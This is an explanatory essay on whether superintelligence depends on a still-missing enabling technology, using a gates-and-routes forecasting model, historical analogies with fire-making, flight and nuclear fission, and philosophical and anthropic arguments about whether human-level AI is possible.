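# Does Superintelligence Depend on a Missing Breakthrough? How Forecasters Have Argued the Question

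## What it means for a capability to wait on an enabling technology

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans, and large organisations of humans, across almost all cognitive work. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, though leading AI companies are openly trying. People who follow their progress disagree about what those companies still lack. Some capabilities depend on an enabling technology, meaning a device, material, technique or idea without which nobody can have them. People could not make fire at will, for example, until they learned to start one by striking or rubbing materials together. Superintelligence may also depend on a technology that is still missing. If so, forecasting its arrival means forecasting when somebody will find that technology, and extending current trends may help little. If nothing is missing,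 extending those trends may be the best method available.

### AGI, compute and the present paradigm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower level on the same scale. It means an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, requires performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI must have every cognitive ability of the human mind, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

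The choice matters a great deal. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, introduced the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 by saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In October Hassabis put AGI two to three years off. The two men may agree on all the facts about the machines. Surveys show the same effect. Sarma and colleagues cite one in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116 for the full automation of labour.

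Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The system must do this in virtually every field, so a program that beats everyone at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not qualify.

Developers train such systems by running examples through a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and adjusting the strength of the links between the units until the outputs improve. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, larger models and more data while keeping the method much the same.

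A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and methods become about three times as efficient. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute per year. They stress that each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain.

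A paradigm is the basic method that a generation of AI systems shares. In the current one, developers pretrain a large neural network to predict human-made text and other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good results. The boundary between paradigms is partly a matter of taste. Genewein and colleagues count added memory, or an ability to keep learning after release, as an evolution of the current paradigm. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more drastic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of adjusting the network.

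### Possible, possible now, and when

There are three separate questions about superintelligence: whether it is possible, whether anyone can reach it with existing technology, and when it will arrive. People often argue as though answering one settled the others.

24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI by 2028 or 2029, although DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. He therefore thinks AGI is possible and coming soon, but that existing techniques are not enough to build it. These views are consistent because he expects somebody to find the missing techniques in the next couple of years. A forecaster could consistently hold the same three views about superintelligence.

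Sarma and colleagues describe a camp that expects a decade or more between AI that fully automates AI research and superintelligent AI, partly because of diminishing returns on research. Someone who gives only that reason could also hold that nothing essential is missing and still expect superintelligence to come late.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it affects society. These dates can be far apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. An enabling technology determines when a capability can first exist, so the discussion below uses that date.

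### Gates, bottlenecks and cost barriers

A route is one complete way of reaching a capability. A gate is an enabling technology that a route needs, that does not yet exist, and that nothing else on that route can replace.

The phrase "a given route" matters because there may be more than one route to a capability. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reports an argument by Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI because text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world. If he is right, that rules out text-only training but not the other routes. LeCun is working on one of them through AMI, a startup that builds "world models", as *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes.

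The condition about replacement excludes many things that look like gates. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers may use up the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. But a network can also learn from simulations, its own practice, or text that other models have written and filtered. If these substitutes work well enough, the shortage of human text is only a nuisance, but if they require a technique that nobody has yet devised, the gate is that technique rather than the text.

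A bottleneck slows progress without stopping it. In April 2026 Hassabis called compute the biggest bottleneck of the moment, 澎湃新闻 reports, and in the same interview thought AGI very likely within five years. Experiments in the physical world are another case. An AI chemist may think a thousand times faster than a human one and still have to wait for the reaction to finish. (Many writers use the word more loosely. Genewein and colleagues list seven "bottlenecks" and say that each could turn out to be a mere friction or a fundamental limit.)

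When something already exists but is too expensive, either more money or falling prices can remove the barrier. If the compute cost of a fixed task drops fourfold each year, which Genewein and colleagues think is a conservative rate, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

One way to sort hard cases is to imagine a buyer with an unlimited budget who may buy only what somebody can already make. If the buyer soon has the capability, the obstacle was cost. If the buyer gets it after a long wait but without any new invention, the obstacle was a bottleneck. If no amount of buying and waiting is enough, the obstacle is a gate. Money can also pay for research that might open the gate, but the test excludes this because the research may not produce the needed discovery.

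The test doesn't always give a clear answer. Theorists have defined an ideal agent, AIXI, that does best on average across all computable tasks. No computer can run it exactly, but Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more compute. In a strict sense, then, one route needs only more compute, but the amount needed grows so fast for each small gain that no real budget could cover it. In practice, this route also waits on an enabling technology, since only a cleverer method or a radically better machine would make it feasible.

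### Gates with names and gates without

Researchers can name some of what they think is missing. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is insufficient for AGI, and they say people are trying to add a near-unlimited working memory, learning that continues after training ends, and sound decision-making in changing environments. But researchers can know that a system must keep learning without knowing a method that would let it, and a forecaster who predicts when the enabling technology will arrive has to predict when that method will be found.

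In other cases, nobody can name the enabling technology in advance. Genewein and colleagues judge true paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict. The closest one can come to describing such a shift is to describe what current systems fail at, but those failures are poor evidence that a breakthrough is needed. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that AI systems in 2019 struggled to talk coherently, and that a year later GPT-3 could write samples of news articles that looked real. An observer in 2019 could not have told from the failures alone whether the remedy was a new idea or a bigger network. The page says the same uncertainty applies today. More insights may be necessary, like the one behind AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, or existing methods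 may cross some threshold with minor adjustments.

Forecasters can argue about when a known enabling technology will arrive, but if the technology has not been identified, they have to assign a probability to something they cannot describe.

### Routes, gates and dates

A small model lies behind most of the debate. A route opens when its last gate opens, and the capability arrives when the first route opens. If T is the date of arrival,

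T = min over routes of (max over that route's gates).

"Max" picks the latest date on each route, because a route needs all of its gates. "Min" picks the earliest route, because one is enough. Take two invented routes:

| Route | Hardware gate | Idea gate | Route opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | chips, 2028 | idea X, 2040 | 2040 |
| B | bigger chips, 2032 | idea Y, 2035 | 2035 |

The chips for Route A are available early, but idea X comes twelve years later. Route B needs better hardware, but its idea is easier to find, and the route becomes feasible in 2035. The capability therefore arrives in 2035, because Route B is ready first.

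Most small changes to the table don't change T. If the chips for route A come in 2027, T is still 2035. T moves year for year with idea Y only between 2032 and 2040. If somebody finds Y before 2032, route B still has to wait for its bigger chips, and if Y comes after 2040, route A gets there first. This is one reason a sensible forecaster may not change a forecast after news of a breakthrough. A breakthrough brings T forward only if it removes the gate that is holding up the fastest route or opens a faster route.

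A new route can make T earlier but never later. If route C opens in 2033, T becomes 2033; if it opens in 2050, T doesn't change. A new gate can only delay T or leave it unchanged. A third gate on route B dated 2038 moves T to 2038, but one dated 2045 moves it only to 2040, because route A then opens first. A new gate on route A alone has no effect, whatever its date. A gate shared by every route matters more, because no route can open before it does. If both routes also need a power source that arrives in 2037, T cannot be earlier than 2037.

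A date calculated from known routes and known enabling technologies could therefore be too late or too early. The true date could be earlier if there is a route nobody has thought of, and later if a known route depends on a technology nobody has noticed. A sceptic has to show that every route, including those not yet imagined, depends on a technology that will arrive late, while a believer needs only one route but has to show that everything it depends on will arrive in time.

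Superintelligence is impossible if every route to it requires a technology that will never exist. It is within reach now if at least one route requires only technologies that already exist. Otherwise, it will come within reach at some future date, near or far.

The formula omits the delay that bottlenecks and cost barriers add after the last gate opens. That delay can change which route arrives first. If route B takes six years to finance and build and route A takes none, A is first, in 2040. The formula also ignores that the dates depend on one another. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They argue that none of the four blocks another and that progress on one may speed up the rest. Recursive self-improvement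 fits the formula least well, because an AI that does good research could bring forward the date of every gate still closed. Some sceptics, as summarised by Sarma and colleagues, reply that current systems may be unable to invent the architectures that would surpass them, in which case humans would still have to open the first gate.

Four positions remain about what stands between present AI and superintelligence.

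Hardware may be the last missing requirement for superintelligence. In that case, the ideas would already exist, and the fastest route would be to wait for a machine that nobody can yet make. Genewein and colleagues give one reason to take this possibility seriously. As models grow, the time spent moving data between chips and memory may offset the gains from extra chips, unless somebody develops new kinds of hardware or connections.

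New ideas may be the final requirement for superintelligence, as LeCun holds. If so, more and better chips would make existing systems cheaper and more capable, but not superintelligent.

A new machine and a new method may both be missing. Even the fastest route to the capability would need both, so progress on only one would not be enough.

A capability may also have no enabling technology left to wait for, and need only money and time to build. Many of the people Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists" hold this view, provided that they are counting on more chips of the kind factories already make. They expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

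## Fire-making, flight and the chain reaction: what earlier technologies show

Early humans used fire long before they could make it. When lightning set grass and trees alight, people who wanted warmth or cooked food could carry a burning branch home and keep feeding it. The materials for lighting a fire already existed: dry wood, tinder, flint and, in some places, iron pyrite. But people didn't know the technique, and no amount of extra flint or firewood would have let them start a fire without it, so fire-making depended on a missing breakthrough.

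### How striking and rubbing start a fire

Fire needs fuel, oxygen and enough energy to start combustion, as the prehistorian Juan Manuel Jiménez Arenas explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *Evidence found that humans made fire 400,000 years ago* (2025). The hard part is concentrating that energy in one small spot.

Striking flint against pyrite, a mineral made of iron and sulphur, throws off sparks hot enough to make good tinder smoulder. The fire-maker puts the smouldering tinder into a bundle of dry grass and blows until it flames. Sorensen, Claud and Soressi (2018) report in *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* that peoples from Alaska to Tierra del Fuego used this method before they had steel. Flint struck on flint also gives sparks, but they are generally too cool to light anything. For well over a million years, people chipped stone tools with nearly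 the same motion used to light a fire, but without the pyrite.

Rubbing works differently. With a bow drill, the fire-maker loops the cord of a small bow round a thin wooden spindle and saws back and forth, so that the spindle spins against a board. The wood chars where the two pieces meet, and the spindle grinds the char into a pile of dust. At around 370 °C the dust begins to glow, as Duncan (2023), in *Lighting a fire using friction requires an understanding of physics principles*, describes. An earlier and more mathematical paper, Duncan (2021), in *The Physics of Fire by Friction*, gives the heating power as

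P = ⅔ × μ × F × S × v

Here μ is the coefficient of friction (about 0.25 for dry wood), F is the force pressing the spindle down, v is the average speed of the bow, and S depends on the shape of the spindle's tip, from 1 for a nearly flat tip to about 2.4 for a hemisphere. Pressing a flat-tipped spindle down with 80 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 kg load, and bowing at 1.5 metres per second gives a power of 20 watts. Halving both the force and the speed reduces the power to 5 watts.

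Those 5 watts may never light a fire, however long the person keeps going. The hot spot loses heat to the surrounding wood and air faster as it gets hotter, so under steady effort its temperature climbs until the losses equal the heat coming in, then levels off. If it levels off at 250 °C, continuing at the same rate only keeps the wood warm. Above the ignition temperature, the char's own reaction with oxygen heats it further. Baugh (2007), in *The Miracle of Fire-by-Friction, Revisited*, defines the ignition temperature as the lowest one at which the dust reacts with oxygen fast enough for its temperature to start rising.

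A fire-maker may also fail for reasons other than lack of effort. PrimitiveWays' *The Miracle of Fire-by-Friction* reports the results of an experimenter who had wasted many hours on willow sapwood, which always gave a coarse, gritty char. He then charred some willow with a match, filed it to a fine powder and found that it caught almost instantly at 700 °F (about 370 °C), so the problem had been the size of the grains rather than the wood itself. By contrast, Duncan says that a practised fire-maker with good materials can expect an ember in well under a minute.

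### When people learned to do it

The oldest good evidence that early humans used fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports burnt bones in a layer between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. Wildfires rarely reach deep into a cave, so somebody probably carried the fire in. Open-air sites in Kenya are of similar age, but their evidence is harder to interpret. At one of them, Chesowanja, the burnt material is a few lumps of baked clay, and *The discovery of fire by humans* concedes that a natural fire nearby could have produced them.

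Evidence of making fire is much rarer. Until 2025 the oldest came from France, where Sorensen and colleagues examined handaxes that Neanderthals had used about 50,000 years ago. Dozens of these tools have small C-shaped dents and parallel scratches. The team produced very similar marks by striking pyrite against replica handaxes, but saw no traces of pyrite on the originals.

*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in December 2025, describes a patch of reddened silt more than 400,000 years old at Barnham, in eastern England. The patch measures about 55 by 30 centimetres and lay close to four handaxes that heat had shattered. Some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C. In the laboratory, heating similar silt at least twelve times, for four hours each time, produced the closest match to the patch's magnetic minerals, which suggests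 that people used the hearth repeatedly. Chemical residues in the patch fit wood burning on the spot better than a regional wildfire.

The evidence above fits either making fire or only keeping it going, so Davis and colleagues rely on two small fragments of pyrite to show that people at Barnham made it. Geologists had examined more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the region and found no pyrite, so the team concludes that people brought it to Barnham to strike sparks.

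The find calls for caution, partly because neither pyrite fragment lay in the hearth. One came from an area some 45 metres away, among heat-cracked flint, and the other from the surface of the ancient soil, where it may have shifted. Scientific American's *Ancient humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than scientists realized* points out that the team found no scars from striking on either the flint or the pyrite. Wil Roebroeks, a specialist in prehistoric fire, praised the analysis but told Metcalfe (2025), in *This could be the oldest evidence of fire-making*, that the researchers "seem to be stretching the evidence". Dennis Sandgathe, who doubts most claims of this kind, found this one quite compelling, but he notes that archaeologists have dug dozens of sites from the period and found pyrite at no other. Its absence elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems, because pyrite crumbles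 in damp air. On balance, somebody at Barnham probably did make fire, but the evidence comes from only one site.

Sandgathe thinks that people discovered and forgot fire-making many times. More recent history makes this believable. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups, several of which did not know how to make fire when ethnographers visited. The Sirionó of Bolivia said they had once known a friction method. If all their fires went out, they raided a neighbouring settlement for a new one. The paper also discusses caves where Neanderthals left less evidence of fire in cold periods than in warm ones, even though they would have needed fire more in the cold. Lightning is less common in cold climates, so the pattern makes sense if those groups depended on it for fire. The paper's computer model supports the idea that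 such groups could even forget how to capture wildfire, especially if the gaps between fires were irregular.

The dates leave a gap of at least 600,000 years between the first good evidence of fire use and the first good evidence of fire-making. The true gap may be smaller, because people could have made fire by twirling sticks long before Barnham and left no trace. Andreu Ollé, another archaeologist whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted, thinks rubbing plant materials is easier than striking sparks. Wooden drills rot, and the oldest drill parts that *The Earliest Matches* (Goren-Inbar, Freikman and colleagues, 2012) identifies are made of clay and stone and are less than 8,000 years old.

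### What fire-making suggests about superintelligence

Fire shows that people can see a capability in nature, want it badly and still be unable to produce it. The parallel with AI is closer for AGI than for superintelligence, since the human brain is a natural example of general intelligence, but there is none in nature of superintelligence.

Fire also shows why effort may look useless until it suddenly works. Someone who rubs sticks together and watches for flames sees nothing for years. Someone with a thermometer would see the wood reach 150 °C, then 200 °C with a better bow drill, and could make a reasonable guess about what reaching 370 °C would take. But that guess depends on knowing that temperature is the quantity to watch and at what temperature wood ignites, and no early human knew either.

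The decisive step may look trivial afterwards. In fire-making, it was a different stone in the left hand, or a finer dust. People were close beforehand in the sense that the change was small, but nobody could have used that fact to predict when someone would make it.

### Flight and the newspaper

People who wanted to fly at the end of the nineteenth century knew they lacked an engine powerful enough for its weight. They could follow progress on this problem because engineers were making petrol engines lighter every year for other reasons. Fewer saw that control was just as serious a problem. An aircraft can roll, pitch and turn at once, and a pilot has to correct all three movements. Otto Lilienthal, the best-known glider pilot of the time, died in a crash in 1896.

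Wilbur and Orville Wright worked on control first. They learned to twist the wings of their gliders to stop them rolling, and linked this to a movable rudder. They added an engine, of about 12 horsepower, only after that. Samuel Langley's rival machine had roughly four times the power but fell into the Potomac River twice in the last months of 1903. Someone who tracked only engines would have expected Langley to fly first.

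If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* quotes "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", an article the *New York Times* published in October 1903. The article estimated that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It said mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers flew two months and eight days later.

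The writer treated past failure as a measure of how far off success was, and borrowed a time scale from a process that works nothing like engineering. The article also named an obstacle, the relation between weight and strength in inorganic materials, but flight didn't require a breakthrough there because spruce, cloth and wire were good enough. People closer to the work did little better. Two years before the flight, a discouraged Wilbur Wright said it would take a thousand years.

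### Szilard's missing element

Nuclear energy developed in a different order, because a physicist understood the mechanism before anyone knew what material would make it work. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, soon thought of a way to do it. If an atom of some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each reaction could set off two more, those two could set off four, and so on. After eighty doublings, the reaction would reach about 10²⁴ atoms, the number in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

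Szilard could therefore state what the missing element had to do, but he didn't know which element did it, or whether any did. He considered beryllium and later tested indium, and neither worked. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons turn uranium into much lighter elements. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus was splitting, and within months several laboratories showed that the splitting releases extra neutrons.

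AI researchers who want a system that keeps learning after its release are in a similar position. Szilard's case suggests that a good specification helps people recognise the answer quickly, since he saw at once why uranium mattered. But he couldn't tell from the specification when the answer would come, and five years of failure had just pushed him towards the wrong conclusion.

Even the discovery of the element did not settle when a bomb would be ready. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that when Szilard helped warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have told it that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Building one still required engineering and money. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars (Grace 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

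### How often a breakthrough shows up as a jump

If a missing technology holds a capability back, discovering that technology might cause a sudden leap in some measure of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. Grace's essay discusses the results.

AI Impacts collected inventions that looked like candidates for sudden jumps in progress, partly from public suggestions, and found historical data on 38 related trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic or the power of explosives. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity was 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the jump is 95 years. They counted jumps of more than 10 years, called those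 of at least 100 years large, and judged by eye whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Twelve of the 38 (32%) had a large, robust jump, and ten events produced all of these jumps. Because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat 32% as a rough upper limit for technological trends in general.

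A selection of their cases shows how loosely jumps and gates go together:

| Event | What changed | Jump on earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size | About 400 years |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Electric signals instead of ships | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Aircraft range | 351 years (speed of carrying a military payload) |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Nuclear instead of chemical energy | About 7,000 years (energy for a given weight) |
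| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | A new class of material | 140 years |
| Penicillin | A new drug | None above 10 years in US syphilis deaths |

The *Great Eastern* didn't depend on a new discovery; as far as Grace can tell, it was built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that big would be good. Penicillin was a real discovery, but its effect is barely visible in the trend in syphilis deaths, because doctors already had a treatment that worked about as well for patients who could tolerate it. A jump and a new enabling technology can therefore each occur without the other. The study gives an upper limit on how common jumps are, but forecasters can't use it to estimate how often capabilities depend on a missing breakthrough.

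The Atlantic flight is the most useful case for AI. The Wrights' first aircraft could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, Grace calculates, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aircraft improved in both speed and range for the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until a plane could cover the whole distance. By then planes were about four times as fast as liners, so steady progress produced a sudden jump in the record. An AI system that needs several skills at once to do a job could produce the same kind of jump without a new idea at that moment.

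A breakthrough may also appear as a change in the rate of progress. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are the clearest example. Their record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought the accepted theory, from 1957, ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 a new kind of ceramic reached that limit, a related one passed 90 kelvin the next year, and from then on the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

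### Where the analogies fail

Successful searches for a technology are better remembered than failed ones. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a chemical way to turn lead into gold, which doesn't exist, but to a contemporary their failures would have looked much like Szilard's with indium. Nobody can count the technologies that people have wanted and not yet found, so we can't estimate the odds of the next success from a list of famous ones. The length of a search is some evidence, though. Karnofsky argues in *Forecasting transformative AI* that thousands of years of failure would make success in the coming decades unlikely, whereas a few decades of failure count for little. AI research is closer to the second case.

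Choosing famous inventions also biases the comparison towards discoveries. The essay *observed patterns around major technological advancements* raises the possibility that AI will consist mostly of scaled-up versions of things that already exist, making it more like big ships and buildings than lasers or nuclear weapons. In that case, Brunel's ships would be a better guide to AI's development than Szilard's work on the nuclear chain reaction.

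A fire either lights or it doesn't, whereas AI has improved gradually. AI Impacts found that between 1984 and 2018 the strength of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a level on a scale of performance, so reaching it is more like flying far enough to cross the Atlantic than like lighting a fire. This weakens the analogy with fire considerably, but gradual progress doesn't prove that nothing is missing. The temperature under a bow drill also rises smoothly, and it can level off before it is hot enough to start a fire.

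Fire-making also differs from AI development in that half-successful attempts did not help people look for pyrite, whereas AI that falls short of superintelligence can already do AI research.

The analogy's most serious limit is that both sides can use it. A sceptic can compare present AI to a wildfire that people carried home. On this view, AI is useful and impressive, but its builders took it from human writing and have not learned to produce intelligence itself. A believer can reply that the spark has already caught and the rest is a matter of adding fuel. For a bow drill, Duncan can tell which account is right, because experiments have put the threshold near 370 °C and anyone can measure how far below it the dust is. Nobody has found the corresponding number for superintelligence, or shown which quantity to measure.

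## Whether anything rules superintelligence out

AI researchers could in principle be looking for something that doesn't exist, as the alchemists were, in which case there would be no date to forecast. People who reject this possibility usually start from the human brain. They argue first that engineers can build a machine with as much general intelligence as a person, and then that machines can go beyond that level. The second claim needs its own support, because the human brain is evidence only that human-level intelligence is possible.

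### The brain as a machine

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, builds the simplest argument from three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine, meaning that they can simulate its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If they emulate it, human-level AI will exist.

He concludes that human-level AI will exist "before long", meaning within centuries, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. His first premise is that the brain is a machine, which he defines as any complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The heart and the liver fit that definition, and biologists have found nothing to suggest that the brain doesn't. His second premise rests on the idea that a computer with enough power can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes.

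Several well-known critics of AI attack one of these premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that human minds outdo any machine. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus denied that people think by following symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use unusual quantum processes, engineers could in principle build devices that use them too.

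John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding or experiencing anything. Chalmers disagrees, but for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour. A system that designs better medicines than any human team would change the world whether or not it was conscious.

The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that something non-physical steers the brain and that engineers could not copy it. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects neurons, though he doesn't regard the question as entirely settled. Anyone who wants to rule out human-level machines for good has to defend something like this objection, and few neuroscientists would.

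### Evolution and the problem of luck

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of this argument. The first is that engineers might rerun something like evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take far more computing power than anyone will have soon, unless cleverer methods save an enormous amount. The second is that because evolution produced intelligence without foresight, the problem might not be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably find some way to solve it.

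There are reasons to expect engineers to do better than natural selection. They can select for intelligence directly, with tests that get harder in small steps, whereas in nature a cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses more energy or takes longer to mature. They can also notice when a design has reached a dead end. But Shulman and Bostrom warn against assuming too much ingenuity from programmers, because someone confident enough in that ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

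Both versions also assume that intelligence was reasonably easy to evolve. Its evolution on Earth is weak evidence for this. Even if life produced human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, any beings who asked how hard it was to evolve would live on a planet where it had happened, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, in which observers' existence limits what they can observe.

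The effect weakens only the inference that a search for human-level intelligence will succeed soon. It doesn't weaken the claim that such intelligence is possible, because one success, however lucky, shows that matter can be arranged to think.

How much it weakens that inference depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people learns that her room is among the first ten. What should she believe about how the coin landed?

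Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she reasons as though she were chosen at random from the group of observers that exists. She would certainly be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 100/101, or about 99%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly cancels the shift towards heads, so she should think heads and tails equally likely.

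SIA overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as in the unlucky scenario. Someone who uses SIA should therefore dismiss the unlucky scenario even if other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. Many people will distrust this conclusion because it settles a question in biology with hardly any biology. SIA also implies that anyone who starts out thinking it even slightly likely that infinitely many observers like her exist should become certain of it.

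The self-sampling assumption (SSA) supports a more cautious conclusion. Under SSA, the fact that intelligence evolved is not evidence by itself, so the evidence has to come from details that observers would not necessarily have seen.

Cleverness has evolved more than once on the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed memory and tool use independently of our line. So did crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Humans could have existed on a planet without clever octopuses or crows, so these animals are evidence that evolving this kind of cleverness isn't extraordinarily hard.

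But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of nervous systems may have been the unlikely step. Their brains may also work in ways that don't scale up to human abilities. No other living species has reached our level of intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following.

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took more than four billion years to appear on a planet that will stay habitable for about five and a half billion in total. There is no obvious reason for the time evolution typically needs to match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually arose much faster, we would probably have found ourselves on a younger Earth. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it appeared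 in time on Earth by luck.

Yet the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and supposes that we hear only about those who succeed. Even if one lock would take a million years on average, the successful people will have opened it in something like fifteen minutes, because we never hear about anyone who took too long. The very hard locks therefore all seem to take about equally long. The time left at the end is about as long as the time spent on each of them, so a large remainder means that there were few hard locks.

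The calculation is short. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that complete them within their habitable period T, the share that finish by t is therefore

(t / T)ⁿ

Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so t/T is 0.8. With three hard steps, 51% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, compared with 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. Earth's timing is therefore consistent with a handful of hard steps but not with hundreds. By the same method, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

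The model has gaps. For example, if most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level thought and that crowds out better types, we could not tell from the timing.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument and that SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Under SSA, intelligence might still be extremely hard to evolve. But much of the luck would probably have been needed early, to produce the first living cells or neurons, and an engineer who starts with a working computer may be able to skip those stages. The argument is still a modest reason for optimism about the later stages, though it can't be used to predict a date.

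### Copying a brain

However lucky evolution was to produce the brain, engineers can study the result. Copying a brain doesn't require repeating the search that produced it, so the selection effect is no objection to building superintelligence by copying one.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how a brain could be copied. Technicians would chemically preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them, probably at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would turn the images into a model by tracing each neuron, finding the synapses where neurons connect, and estimating the strength of each connection. A computer would then run the model, joined to a simulated body in a simulated environment. This would require a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part affects its neighbours, but not an understanding of how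 the brain produces intelligence.

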